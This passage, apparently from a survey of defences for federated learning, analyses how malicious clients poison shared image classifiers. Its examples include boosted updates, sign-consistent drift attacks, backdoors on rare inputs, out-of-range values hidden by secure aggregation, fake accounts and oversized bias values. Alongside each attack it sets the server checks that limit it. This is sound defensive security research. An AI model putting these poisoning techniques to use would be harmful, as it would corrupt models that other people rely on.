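A shift smaller than the noise can still do damage, because attackers coordinate their shifts across weights. For example, suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs, all equal to 1, through weights near zero. With 100 clients, rounding noise of 0.1 per weight changes the sum by about 0.1 × √1,000 = 3.2, since the errors partly cancel. A single attacker shifts each weight by 0.01, a tenth of the noise, but always in the same direction, so the sum changes by 10. In this example, one attacker changes the sum more than the noise does once the neuron has more than 100 inputs.

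### Shifts that accumulate over rounds

The per-weight bound covers one round, and the next round starts from the shifted model. Suppose that honest training has no effect on some weight, so honest clients on average return the value w that they received, while the attackers always send +a. Then

w_next = (1 − f/M)·w + (f/M)·a

and subtracting both sides from a gives

a − w_next = (1 − f/M)·(a − w)

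Each round multiplies the gap between a weight and the attackers' extreme by 1 − f/M. If the attackers' share f/M is 10 per cent, about 12 per cent of the original gap (0.9^20) remains after 20 rounds. A weight that started at 0.3 has then reached 0.91.

| Attacker share | Rounds to cover half the distance | Covered after 20 rounds | Covered after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2% | 10% |
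| 1% | 69 | 18% | 63% |
| 10% | 7 | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If the server samples clients at random, the number of attackers varies from round to round, but the attackers' share of all enrolled clients still determines how fast the expected gap shrinks.

Rounding noise also accumulates, but more slowly. If the weight starts at zero, with 100 honest clients and no training effect, its standard deviation grows from 0.1 after one round to 0.43 after 20. In the first few rounds, the standard deviation grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while the attackers' shift grows almost linearly.

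For weights that matter to the task, honest training pushes back. A simple model shows how much this helps. Let the honest clients prefer the value w*, and let their local training close a fraction c of the distance to it in each round. If the attackers always send −a, the weight settles at a distance from w* of

(f/M)·(a + w*) / (f/M + (1 − f/M)·c)

If c = 1, honest training fully restores the weight in every round, and the formula reduces to the one-round distance. With w* = 0.3, a range of 1 and a 10 per cent attacker share, the weight then settles at 0.17. If training closes half the distance per round (c = 0.5), the weight settles at 0.06. If it closes a tenth (c = 0.1), the weight settles at −0.38, more than five times as far from 0.3 as attackers could move it in one round.

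Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove a related result for any defence that treats clients interchangeably in each round and keeps no record of who sent what. Even when the training error is bowl-shaped, attackers can leave such a defence with a permanent error of at least the order of δσ²/μ on some problems, where δ is the attacker share, σ² the variance of the honest gradients and μ the curvature of the bowl. The error grows as the bowl gets flatter, because a flatter bowl pulls the weights back less strongly, like a small c in the model above. Plain averaging of grid messages keeps no such record either. As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose that each client send a running average of its own updates, which reduces the honest noise and exposes small shifts that persist.

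The attackers' shifts add up only if they keep pushing in the same direction. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) makes this consistency a design rule for attacks on clipping. Xie and colleagues found that two earlier attacks often reversed direction on more than a third of the weights from one round to the next, undoing part of their own work. Their attack, PoisonedFL, picks a random sign for every weight at the start and keeps it throughout. It was effective in their tests of existing defences and needs no knowledge of the honest clients' data. Against defences that accept continuous values, it must also adjust the size of its messages to avoid filtering. On a two-value grid this step is unnecessary, since the attacker can send the same string of −1s and +1s in every round.

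### A fixed box or an unlimited drift

A weight grid limits this drift because no shared weight can leave the interval from −a to +a, even if all the clients are malicious. The model therefore stays in a box with sides of length 2a. But if useful weights have a size of about 0.05 and a is 1, the box extends twenty times farther than the model needs in every direction. It also contains the random corner that PoisonedFL would aim for, where every weight is −1 or +1 regardless of the data.

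With an update grid of step γ, where clients send −γ or +γ, attackers can alter the change in one round by at most 2γf/M, which is very little if γ is small. Unlike a weight grid, an update grid does not bound the weights themselves, so over T rounds the total alteration can reach 2γfT/M if honest training does not respond. If the honest changes average zero, the attackers contribute γf/M per round, or 0.001 with a step of 0.01 and a 10 per cent share. After 20 rounds, a weight that started at zero has moved by 0.02, compared with 0.88 on a weight grid of range 1. The update grid needs 880 rounds to reach 0.88, but the weight can keep moving after that. The move from 0.3 to 5, which took 470 rounds of unanimous votes in the earlier example, takes the attackers 4,700 rounds on their own.

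The server can slow this drift by reducing the step as training proceeds. If the step in round t is 0.01/√t, the same attackers move the weight by about 0.06 instead of 1 over 1,000 rounds. With 0.01/t, they move it by less than 0.01. Honest clients then need more rounds to repair earlier damage, because their steps shrink too.

Resistance from honest clients can also stop the drift altogether. Li and colleagues prove this for RSA, whose server steps work like an update grid, when the training error is bowl-shaped and the step shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The models then settle near the best solution, at a distance that grows in proportion to the number of attackers, as the one-round bound does. The proof does not cover neural networks, because their training error is not bowl-shaped, and an update grid sets no final limit on the drift of a weight that honest training leaves alone.

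## Does the protection come from the limited range or from the discreteness?

A two-value grid restricts each message to −a or +a, which limits its size and also excludes every value in between. The derivation of the per-weight bound uses only the limit on size, so the bound would still hold if messages could take any value between −a and +a.

A limited range and discreteness can each be imposed without the other. If clients may send any whole number, however large, an attacker who wanted to send 47.3 to move the average of ten clients to 5 can send 47 and get 4.97. If clients may instead send any real number, but the server replaces values outside the range −1 to +1 with the nearer endpoint, the same attacker can move the average no lower than 0.17 and no higher than 0.37, the same limits as on the grid.

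In Yue and colleagues' FedVote, a client that sent its squashed weights without rounding them would face the same limit. Compression alone does not protect the average either. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026), clients sent a random selection of their entries, which shortened the messages but did not limit the size of the entries. Attackers multiplied their entries by −2 before sending them. Plain averaging of these compressed messages performed worst of the methods compared.

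### Two levels, sixteen levels and continuous values

Suppose ten of 100 clients are attackers, and weights are limited to the range −1 to 1. For some weight, every honest client holds 0.05 and rounds it stochastically, while the attackers send −1.

| Permitted values | Expected average without attackers | Expected average with ten attackers | Standard deviation from honest rounding | Distance of −1 from the honest mean, in standard deviations of one honest message |
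|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0.05 | −0.055 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 16 equally spaced values | 0.05 | −0.055 | 0.004 | 24 |
| Any value from −1 to +1 | 0.05 | −0.055 | 0 | depends on how much honest weights differ |

The attackers do equally well in all three rows, because −1 is a permitted value in each. Honest clients do much worse on the two-value grid, where rounding alone makes the average negative in roughly a quarter of rounds. With sixteen values this practically never happens.

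The last column shows that coarse grids also make attackers harder to detect. The attackers' −1 looks like an honest message on the two-value grid, but on the sixteen-value grid, a server that can see individual messages would detect ten clients sending −1 while all the others send about 0.07 or −0.07. The server could discard those ten messages, or the attackers could avoid detection by sending less extreme values, which would reduce their influence. Secure aggregation removes this advantage of the finer grid because it hides individual messages from the server.

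### What a smaller set of messages changes

Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) argue for discreteness in *FRL*, on the grounds that poisoning succeeds mainly because clients can choose from a huge continuous space of updates, which lets an attacker search for the most damaging one. Defences such as Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, which drops the largest and smallest values for each weight before averaging, define a safe region, but an attacker can still search within it because it is also continuous. In their method, clients send only a ranking of the network's connections. Four connections have 24 possible rankings, compared with 2^128 possible combinations of values for four 32-bit numbers.

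A two-value grid allows 16 messages for four weights, but for a million weights it allows 2^1,000,000. Nobody could search that set exhaustively, and an attacker rarely needs to. Suppose it estimates that raising weight i by one unit increases the damage by g_i. The total damage from a message x is then approximately

g_1·x_1 + g_2·x_2 + … + g_d·x_d

and the attacker maximises it by sending +a wherever g_i is positive and −a wherever it is negative. This message is a corner of the box of permitted values, and every grid with range a contains all the corners. Mozaffari and colleagues' own worst-case attack on rankings is similarly simple: the attackers send the reverse of an honest ranking.

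Discreteness restricts an attacker who needs an exact value between grid values. On the two-value grid, one attacker can contribute only −1 or +1 to a weight. But ten colluding attackers can choose among eleven totals, from −10 to +10 in steps of 2. With 100 clients, these totals move the average in steps of 0.02, which is smaller than the rounding noise.

The grid also prevents an attacker from tuning the size of its update. The MinMax attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, looks for the largest multiplier that keeps a malicious update no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. On the grid of −1 and +1, all messages have the same Euclidean length, and two messages that differ in n weights are 2√n apart. An attacker therefore has no multiplier to choose, but it can still choose which weights to flip and how many. The server can also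 no longer recognise an attacker by the size of its message.

*On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) suggests that attackers can succeed within such restrictions. Its attacks trained malicious models to maximise the shared model's error, then fitted them to the rules of three privacy protocols. The resulting messages obeyed the rules but still destabilised training or significantly reduced accuracy.

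Discreteness still has two benefits against an attacker who needs only the extreme values. With one bit per weight, every string of the right length is a valid message, so the server doesn't have to check for oversized values. The server can also take a majority vote on each weight, although a median does much the same for continuous values.

The experiments of Mozaffari and colleagues do not show that discreteness is the deciding factor. In one, 1,000 clients trained a photograph classifier, with 25 taking part in each round. With 10 per cent malicious clients, the accuracy of one-bit signSGD fell from 79.1 to 39.7 per cent, while two continuous methods, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, still reached 56.3 and 58.8 per cent. With 20 per cent malicious clients, signSGD fell to 10.0 per cent, equivalent to guessing among ten classes, while the ranking method, which is also discrete, still reached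 69.5 per cent. But on handwritten characters with 20 per cent malicious clients, signSGD did far better than Multi-Krum (55.1 against 23.7 per cent) and about as well as the trimmed mean (56.2 per cent).

### Clipping the length of the whole update

The main continuous rival to a grid limits the length of a client's whole update instead of each entry. The length ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it exceeds a limit C, the server shrinks all entries by the same factor:

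clipped x = x · min(1, C/‖x‖)

Clipping limits each update to length C, so boosting an update that already has that length has no effect. Two clipped updates are at most 2C apart, so f attackers among M clients can shift the average by at most 2Cf/M, however many weights the network has. *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning* (2021) proves that clipping the update works better than clipping the trained weights.

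Neither an update grid nor clipping always sets the tighter limit. Suppose a network has a million weights and every honest update changes each weight by 0.001, so an honest update has length 0.001 × 1,000 = 1. One server uses an update grid with values −0.01 and +0.01, and another clips updates to a maximum length of C = 1. Each server has 100 clients, one of them malicious.

- **Total distance.** A message on the grid has length 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so the attacker can shift the average by up to 2 × 10/100 = 0.2. Under clipping, the limit is 2 × 1/100 = 0.02, a tenth of that.
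- **A single weight.** On the grid, the attacker can shift any one weight by at most 2 × 0.01/100 = 0.0002. Under clipping, it can put the whole length of its message into one weight, and the limit is 0.02, a hundred times as much.

Whenever C lies between a and a√d, clipping sets the tighter limit on the update's overall length, and the grid sets the tighter limit on any single weight. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021) note in *RoFL* that researchers often prefer length limits because these let honest updates make large changes to a few weights. RoFL supports both kinds of limit on encrypted updates. It also rounds each entry to 8 or 16 bits, because its cryptographic proofs work on whole numbers, but the protection comes from the range or length limit that the client proves its update meets.

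A server could apply both limits, but on a two-value grid a tight total limit would distort honest updates. In the example, rounding gives every honest message a length of 10 as well, although the update behind it has length 1. Clipping at 1 would shrink all of these messages tenfold. With sixteen values between −0.01 and +0.01, a rounded honest message has a length of only about 1.15. The server can then set C to 1.2 without distorting such messages, and enforce a per-weight limit of 0.0002 and a total limit of 0.024 together.

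Early experiments made limits on update length look very effective. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, trained a digit classifier on data from 3,383 writers, with 30 clients per round, one of them malicious. The attacker wanted the model to read certain writers' sevens as ones and trained its update to stay within the limit. Most honest updates had lengths below 2. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor, but a limit of 3 did, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

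Later work found that a limit on update length can fail against backdoors on rare inputs. Lycklama and colleagues, in a 2023 revision, set the limit at 1.5 times the median length of the clients' updates, so that it shrinks as training converges. One attacker took part in every round. Backdoors on common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time. Backdoors on rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, passed 50 per cent after 75 rounds, and a similar attack on photographs did so after 500. Honest clients have few such examples, so they do little to correct the model. Training on mislabelled data often worked about as well as designing the update directly. Such an attack does not depend on large values, so a per-weight range is unlikely to stop it either. Even so, *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), which introduced one of the strongest attacks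 that Lycklama and colleagues tested, calls length limits necessary against boosted updates.

Clipping gives attackers the same kind of leverage as a grid, because they can always send a message of the maximum length, while most honest updates are shorter. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) therefore shrinks updates that exceed the median length to a second, smaller limit. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a simple example for centred clipping, which limits each message's distance from a reference point to τ. If f of the M clients are attackers and send τ/2 while the honest clients send 0, no message exceeds the limit and the result is fτ/(2M). As on a grid, the harm is proportional to the attacker share times the range. Krum or a geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance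 to all messages) would return 0 if the attackers were a small enough minority. Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) propose a new averaging rule to reduce this bias in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*.

Many recent systems use clipping as a first stage. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) clips each update and then applies a trimmed mean. Clipping is also useful when a server that samples clients at random happens to draw mostly attackers. A median can then fail completely, but a limit on message size still holds. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) uses clipping to keep training robust when only some clients take part.

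### Clipping combined with sparsification

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar et al., 2021) adds a second restriction, which applies to the average instead of the messages.

1. Each client clips its own update to length L, and the server averages the results.
2. The server adds the average to a store of changes left over from earlier rounds.
3. It applies only the k entries of the store with the largest magnitudes to the model, and keeps the rest for later.

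To appear among the k largest entries, attackers need to push hard on a few weights, but clipping limits how hard they can push.

Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on the final distance between the poisoned model and the model that would have resulted without attackers. This distance can exceed the sum of the attackers' contributions, because honest clients compute different updates once the model has moved. Let ρ be the largest contribution of the attackers in one round, Λ the sum of the server's step sizes over all rounds, and c the most that any entry of the update can change per unit of distance between two models. Without sparsification, the limit is

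Λ · (1 + d·c)^Λ · ρ

With it, the limit becomes

Λ · (1 + 2k·c)^Λ · (ρ + 2γ)

if 2k is smaller than d, where γ is the most that the server holds back in a round. With seven million weights, c = 0.0000001 and Λ = 10, the middle factor is about 200 without sparsification. With k = 1,000 it is about 1.002.

The guarantee is weaker than it looks. The term 2γ remains even with no attackers, so the limit can be far from tight. Panda and colleagues also set ρ to the attacker share times L, but their proof measures ρ as a sum of absolute values, whereas clipping limits the square root of a sum of squares. The sum of absolute values can be up to √d times larger, so a strict limit would need a larger ρ.

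The experiments were more favourable. Panda and colleagues simulated a photograph task with 100,000 clients, 2 per cent of them malicious, and 100 clients took part in each round. The attackers wanted the model to mislabel 500 chosen images. They succeeded on all of them against clipping alone, but on only 4.6 per cent against SparseFed. However, in one test without attackers, k = 1,000, the paper's setting for this network, reduced accuracy from 90.0 to 79.8 per cent. With k = 50,000, accuracy was 87.0 per cent, close to the 88.0 per cent with clipping alone.

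### Recent comparisons with discrete messages

Lan and colleagues provide the closest recent comparison between discrete and continuous defences. They tested their one-bit update grid against a geometric median of full-precision updates, using four attacks on each of two image tasks, with 10 per cent of clients malicious. The geometric median was more accurate in all eight cases, by 5 to 34 percentage points. It did worse in a separate test on clothing images, where more than 30 per cent of clients sent copies of one honest client's update.

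This copying attack also gives a rough idea of how much the grid reduces accuracy when no client sends an oversized message. With 10 per cent malicious clients, ordinary averaging reached 85.3 per cent on the clothing images and the one-bit grid reached 67.7. On photographs, the figures were 64.0 and 56.7. Rounding may not be the only cause of the gap, because the grid also had a fixed range of 0.01 and cut off larger changes. In tests without attackers, Lan and colleagues got better accuracy by adjusting the range during training. They switched this off for the attack tests because malicious clients could have manipulated the reports that guide the adjustment.

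An experiment to separate the two effects would have to keep the range, the clients and the averaging rule fixed and vary only the number of permitted values. Neither Lan and colleagues nor Mozaffari and colleagues tested continuous updates clamped to the same range as their discrete ones. The algebra shows which part of the design produces the worst-case bound, but it remains unclear how much rounding helps or harms a trained network under attack.

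## What the server must check for the bound to hold

The bound of 2af/M assumes that every weight the server averages lies between −a and +a, so the server has to enforce that range itself. Honest clients stay within it by rounding their weights, but an attacker runs its own software and can skip the rounding. If the server reads each weight as a 32-bit number and averages whatever arrives, one client can still send 47.3.

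### Message formats and range checks

With one bit per weight, every weight is guaranteed to be in range, because the server decodes 0 as −a and 1 as +a. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* gives this as the reason boosting fails against SignFed, whose server accepts only −1 and +1.

A three-value grid needs two bits per weight, which leaves one of the four bit patterns unused. If the server reads the bits as signed integers, that pattern decodes to −2, and one attacker can shift the average by 3/M instead of 2/M. An eight-bit field allows values from −128 to 127. If the format can encode values outside the grid, the server must check every entry. It can either reject a message that contains an invalid entry or move the entry to the nearer end of the permitted range, and both restore the bound.

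### When encryption hides the messages

Secure aggregation prevents this comparison. In a common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its message and the other subtracts. Every message then looks random, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The arithmetic wraps around after a fixed number of values, which must be large enough to represent every possible sum. For 100 clients that each send −1 or +1, the sum lies between −100 and +100, so every entry needs at least eight bits. An attacker can use those eight bits to send values other than −1 or +1.

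Suppose the values of the 99 honest clients for some weight sum to 31. An attacker who keeps to the grid can lower the average only to 0.30, but can lower it to −0.60 by sending −91 instead. The server then sees a total of −60, which 100 honest clients could also have produced.

*MUD-PQFed* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes this way of hiding and adds that a total outside the possible range still does not identify the client responsible. Its early experiments used a digit classifier with 24,330 weights, each restricted to −1, 0 or 1. Accuracy did not suffer when up to five of 25 clients replaced 600 of the weights with random permitted values, but this is weak evidence about attacks within the grid, because random values mostly cancel. When a single client added 50 to each of those 600 weights in every fifth round, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell most when few clients took part.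 This follows from the algebra if the server checks nothing.

### Finding the culprits in small groups

MUD-PQFed, Ma and colleagues' defence, checks the totals of small groups of clients. With 16 clients, the server arranges them in a four-by-four square and treats each row and each column as a group, so every client belongs to two groups.

1. For each of its two groups, a client adds a random mask s to every weight w and sends the masked value m = w + s. The masks within a group sum to zero. The client also sends g^s, where g is a public number. This commits the client to s, because nobody can feasibly compute a large random s from g^s.
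2. The server multiplies the commitments within each group. The product is 1 if the masks really sum to zero.
3. The server divides g^m by g^s, which gives g^w, and checks that each client sent the same w to both groups.
4. The server adds up the masked messages in each group. The masks cancel, and the server checks whether the total is possible for honest clients.
5. If both of a client's groups fail, the server treats the client as malicious. It leaves the failed groups out of the average.

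The fourth step limits an attacker less than checking each message would. The total of a group of d clients must lie between −da and +da, so one member can change it by up to 2da without failing the check, and can shift the average of all M clients by up to 2da/M. The table shows the effect for 100 clients and a range of 1.

| What the server can check | Largest undetected shift by one attacker |
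|---|---|
| Each message | 0.02 |
| Totals of groups of ten | 0.2 |
| The total of all clients | 2 |
| Nothing | As far as the number format allows |

The attacker can reach these limits only by guessing the honest totals well, since an overshoot fails the check.

MUD-PQFed caught every malicious client in tests where one to three of them added between 20 and 30 to each of 600 weights. Accuracy stayed close to its level without an attack in the tests where Ma and colleagues measured it. Smaller changes went undetected for longer. A client that added 6 to each of 140 weights was not detected for 20 rounds, but it had almost no effect on accuracy. They did not test backdoors, which need not lower accuracy at all.

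The method also flags honest clients as attackers. If two attackers are in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns fail, and the honest clients at the other two crossings are flagged too. With 16 clients, this affects two of the 14 honest ones. Arranging the clients in a cube, so that each belongs to three groups, prevents this for two attackers but uses more bandwidth. In the worst case for a ten-by-ten square, ten attackers occupy ten different rows and columns, every group fails, and the server has nothing left to average.

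The square arrangement quadruples the traffic, from 15.6 to 62.6 kilobytes per client in the three-value experiment, because each client sends two masked copies and two sets of commitments. The third step also undermines the encryption because it gives the server g^w, which can only be 1/g, 1 or g on a grid of −1, 0 and 1. The server can learn each client's weight by comparing g^w with these three numbers. It could also reject any other value immediately, without needing groups, but the messages would no longer be secret.

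### Noise that hides boosting

Privacy noise makes checking harder because honest clients may then send large values. In DP-SignFed, the private variant of SignFed from 2020, clients add whole-number noise to their signs before encrypting them. The server learns only the sum and moves each weight by a fixed step in the direction of the sum's sign.

The noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a million weights, 100 clients and a noise setting of σ = 1, the formula in *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* gives noise with a standard deviation of 100 in each message and 1,000 in the sum. Messages need 21 or 22 bits per weight in the experiments. The attackers left out the noise and multiplied their signs by 5,000. In this example, one such message is 50 times as large as the sum of all 100 honest clients' signs when those signs agree, and five times the standard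 deviation of the noise in the sum.

In these early experiments, training failed even when only 1 per cent of the selected clients were malicious. Backdoors also worked far better against DP-SignFed than against SignFed, which adds no noise. When 10 per cent of clients tried to make the model misread handwritten fives, its accuracy on fives fell to zero under DP-SignFed but was 97 per cent under SignFed. In another test, 2 per cent of clients tried to make the model read zeros as ones, and no honest client had any zeros. The backdoor succeeded on at least 98 per cent of zeros under DP-SignFed and on none under SignFed.

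The server's step was only 0.001, so no weight could move farther than that in a round. The attackers instead exceeded the other part of the bound, the limit on how much each client contributes to the decision. A range check would only partly fix this. It could reject a value of 5,000, but it would have to accept values up to several hundred to let nearly all honest messages through in the example above. An attacker who always sends 500 would still count as much as 500 honest signs. Lan and colleagues' one-bit method avoids the problem by putting the privacy noise into the choice of the bit, but its drawback is the wider range described earlier.

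### Secret bits shared among several servers

*ScionFL*, by Ben-Itzhak, Vargaftik and colleagues, keeps one-bit messages secret by having the client split each bit into random one-bit shares, one for each server. The shares add up to an even number for a 0 and an odd number for a 1. The bit stays secret even if all servers but one collude. Any shares a client sends combine to 0 or 1, so the format still limits the client to two values even though the servers can't see which one it sent.

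The work moves to the servers, which need the ordinary sum of the bits. For two shares, b_1 and b_2, the hidden bit equals

b_1 + b_2 − 2·b_1·b_2

and the servers must exchange data to compute the product, because neither may see the other's share. With 500 clients per round, a small digit classifier and three servers, a direct implementation needed 16.14 gigabytes of traffic between the servers in each round. Two approximations reduced this to 0.94 gigabytes. Accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 98.71 per cent, against 99.04 per cent for the exact calculation. On a photograph task with 40 clients per round, the loss was about 3 percentage points. Clients send almost nothing beyond their one bit per weight.

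The bound holds only if the servers also set constant values for 0 and 1, because the bits alone do not limit the range. In the main version of ScionFL, each client sends its own two values along with its bits, so an attacker can send a million. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues also describe a version in which all clients use the smallest and largest values found across the group. In that version, one attacker who reports a million widens the range for everyone and adds enormous rounding noise to the honest clients' messages.

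ScionFL instead adds a defence called Aura, which shrinks any decoded message longer than three times the average length. It then discards the messages whose directions differ most from the average of all the original messages. In the test, 20 per cent of the 50 clients were malicious, ten clients took part in each round, and the attackers used MinMax, which keeps malicious updates within the spread of honest ones. The attack reduced accuracy by up to 20 per cent without Aura, and by at most 7.7 or 10.7 per cent with it, depending on the rounding method.

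This test did not include boosting, and the published algorithm looks weak against it. Suppose nine honest messages have length 1 and an attacker's message has length 1,000. The average length is 100.9, so Aura shrinks the attacker's message only to about 303. The average direction is also almost the same as the attacker's, so the honest messages look like the outliers. Fixed values for 0 and 1 would rule out this attack before Aura is applied.

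*TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) uses secret sharing to take a majority vote on signs. The protocol reveals only which side won in each group of devices, whereas ordinary secure aggregation would reveal the exact vote count for every weight. It also tolerates missing and corrupted shares. If the shares of n devices lie on a polynomial of degree δ, the local server recovers the right result with e corrupted and s missing shares as long as 2e + s ≤ n − δ − 1. With 21 devices and degree 10, that allows five corrupted shares or ten missing ones. This error correction only repairs shares that are inconsistent with one another, so catching a device that consistently shares 50 instead of +1 requires a check on the input itself.

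### Proofs that a hidden message is valid

A zero-knowledge proof can provide that check by letting a client convince the server that a hidden message meets some condition without revealing anything else about the message. *ByzSFL* (2025) uses these proofs because encryption makes even a simple limit on the size of updates harder to enforce.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines such proofs with secure aggregation on a single server. The server adds up the clients' encrypted messages, and a small committee of clients helps it recover the key that decrypts the sum. This key is much shorter than the messages. Each client proves that it followed these steps and that its message respects a limit on its Euclidean length or its largest entry. Malicious clients can then influence the result only by choosing false inputs within the permitted range, as the per-weight bound requires.

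Such a proof suits a grid well if clients encode the permitted values as whole numbers. On the grid of −1, 0 and 1, every whole number from −1 to 1 is a permitted value. On the two-value grid, the same proof would also allow 0, but this does not loosen the bound because 0 lies inside the range.

Armadillo needs three rounds of communication for each sum, however many clients take part, while the best earlier system with the same guarantee needs 9 to 13 for a thousand clients. However, an Armadillo client does about 1.6 times as much computation as a client in that system. Some older systems, including Lycklama and colleagues' RoFL, have to abandon the sum when they detect an invalid message, so one attacker can block training by sending an invalid message in every training round. Armadillo removes the invalid message and continues. Its tests assume that at most 5 per cent of clients are malicious,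 far below the share in most poisoning experiments.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that practical systems have clients prove simple statements, because clients do much of the computing. A range proof is among the simpler proofs. Clients can also prove that they carried out a training step correctly, which would rule out invented weights but not poisoned data.

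### False data sizes and false identities

If the server weights clients by their reported data sizes, attackers who send valid messages can still raise their share of the total weight by overstating how much data they have. SignFed ignores data sizes for this reason.

Ignoring reported data sizes may reduce accuracy. *Robust Quantity-Aware Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Yi, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared aggregation rules on three tasks without attackers, where honest clients had very unequal amounts of data. Six rules that ignored data sizes did worse than three that used them. But five of the six also discard or replace messages, so the gap does not isolate the effect of ignoring sizes. Under attack, the rules that trusted reported sizes became less accurate as the attackers exaggerated their sizes more.

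One compromise is to cap the reported sizes. If no client may count more than c times as much as the smallest honest one, the attackers' share of the total weight is at most

f·c / (f·c + M − f)

With ten attackers among 100 clients and c = 2, this is 18 per cent, and the largest shift on a grid of range 1 rises from 0.2 to 0.36. Yi and colleagues tested an earlier, looser rule that shrinks the largest reported sizes until no tenth of the clients holds more than half of the data, so the same ten attackers could still shift a weight by up to 1. Training with this rule was stable under attack but lost some accuracy, because the rule also cut the sizes of honest clients with a lot of data.

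FedRA assumes that honest clients with more data should produce more similar updates. It multiplies the distance between two updates by a factor that grows with both clients' reported dataset sizes, and excludes the clients with the highest scores. A client that claims a lot of data must therefore send an update close to the others to avoid exclusion. This would work less well on a two-value weight grid, because two honest clients whose weights are near zero send different values about half the time, however much data they hold. FedRA also needs access to individual messages, which secure aggregation hides.

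The bound is stated in terms of clients, and one attacker can run many of them. *Federated Learning in Adversarial Settings* makes this point about SignFed, where an attacker who cannot boost can gain influence only by adding clients. If 1,000 honest clients have enrolled and an attacker registers 1,000 accounts, the attacker controls, on average, half of the clients in each round, and all of their messages can pass the range checks. Cryptographic keys don't prevent this unless the issuer limits how many each person can get. Such a limit is feasible for a group of hospitals but much harder for a public phone app, and Ben-Itzhak and colleagues remark that the large number of clients makes their reputations hard to verify.

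### Parameters left off the grid

Many networks with coarse weights keep some parameters continuous because rounding them would do too much harm. If the server doesn't limit the values clients send for these parameters, the attack from the start of the report works again, even through a single parameter. For example, an image classifier scores each class and chooses the highest. Its final layer often adds a constant, called a bias, to each score. If one of 100 clients sends 100,000 for the bias of the class "cat", the average rises by about 1,000 and the model labels nearly every picture a cat, even if all its other weights are on the grid.

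Normalisation layers offer a similar opening. A batch normalisation layer turns each signal x into

s·(x − m)/√(v + ε) + b

where m and v are the mean and variance of the signal, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and s and b are trained. Some systems also average stored values of m and v across clients. An attacker who sends an enormous v makes the fraction almost zero, so the layer outputs roughly b for every input and the network can no longer tell its inputs apart. A large negative v puts a negative number under the square root.

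FedVote closes both openings, because its normalisation layers have no s or b and its clients never train or send the final layer. Yue and colleagues also computed the mean and variance from the current batch of examples, so clients send no stored statistics. During training, the other layers adapt to the fixed final layer. The server, like the clients, can generate that layer from the shared seed, and an attacker who alters its own copy affects the shared model only through its votes on the other weights.

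To train such parameters, the server can instead accept continuous values and clamp each one to a fixed range. The per-weight bound then covers them too, since it doesn't depend on rounding. The server has to choose each range carefully, because a shift that is harmless in one of a million ordinary weights can change many predictions in a final bias.

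## Averaging and voting on discrete messages

Once every message is valid, the server must combine them, either by averaging the permitted values or by taking a majority vote on each weight.

### What averaging leaves to attackers

On a grid of −1 and +1, suppose the honest messages for some weight have mean h and all f attackers send the value with the opposite sign. The honest clients contribute (M − f)·|h| in total and the attackers subtract f, so the average changes sign whenever

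|h| < f/(M − f)

For 31 clients, this gives the following thresholds.

| Attackers among 31 clients | Attacker share | Attackers reverse the sign if the honest mean is closer to zero than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 16% | 0.19 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.48 |
| 15 | 48% | 0.94 |

The table suggests why plain FedVote, which equals federated averaging in expectation, lost accuracy so quickly as Yue and colleagues added attackers. In that test, which used photographs, the attackers saw the other messages and sent the opposite of the aggregate. A few attackers reverse only the weights on which the honest clients are almost evenly split, but 15 reverse nearly every weight on which the honest clients are not unanimous. The next round then starts from the damaged model.

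### Majority vote and the honest margin

Under a majority vote, the server sets each weight to the value that most clients sent. Let A honest clients send the leading value and B the other one. The attackers do best by all sending the other value, which makes the count A against B + f. They win if B + f > A, or

f > A − B

The right-hand side is the honest margin. If f equals it, the vote is tied, and FedVote breaks ties at random.

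Suppose ten of 100 clients are malicious. If 80 honest clients send +1 and ten send −1, the margin is 70. The attackers can only change the count to 80 against 20, so a majority vote keeps the weight at +1, while averaging would lower it from 0.78 to 0.6. If the honest clients instead split 47 to 43, the margin is 4 and five attackers are enough to reverse the vote. With all ten, −1 wins by 53 to 47, and the weight moves the full width of the grid, from +1 to −1, while an average would move only from 0.04 to −0.06.

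The margin among honest clients equals (M − f)·|h|, so attackers reverse a vote exactly when they would reverse the sign of an average. Voting removes the harm to weights with wide margins but increases it for weights with narrow ones. The per-weight bound of 2af/M does not apply to a majority vote, because one attacker can decide a close vote. FedVote uses the average vote to start each client's next round and the majority vote to produce the compact two-value network that devices finally run.

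A majority vote tolerates any minority of attackers only if the honest clients agree. If each honest client votes wrongly on a weight with probability 0.3, attackers who know the right answer need a share of just 29 per cent to win on average. Yue and colleagues prove that, for independent votes with an average error probability s below one half, the majority is wrong with probability at most

[2s·e^(1 − 2s)]^(M/2)

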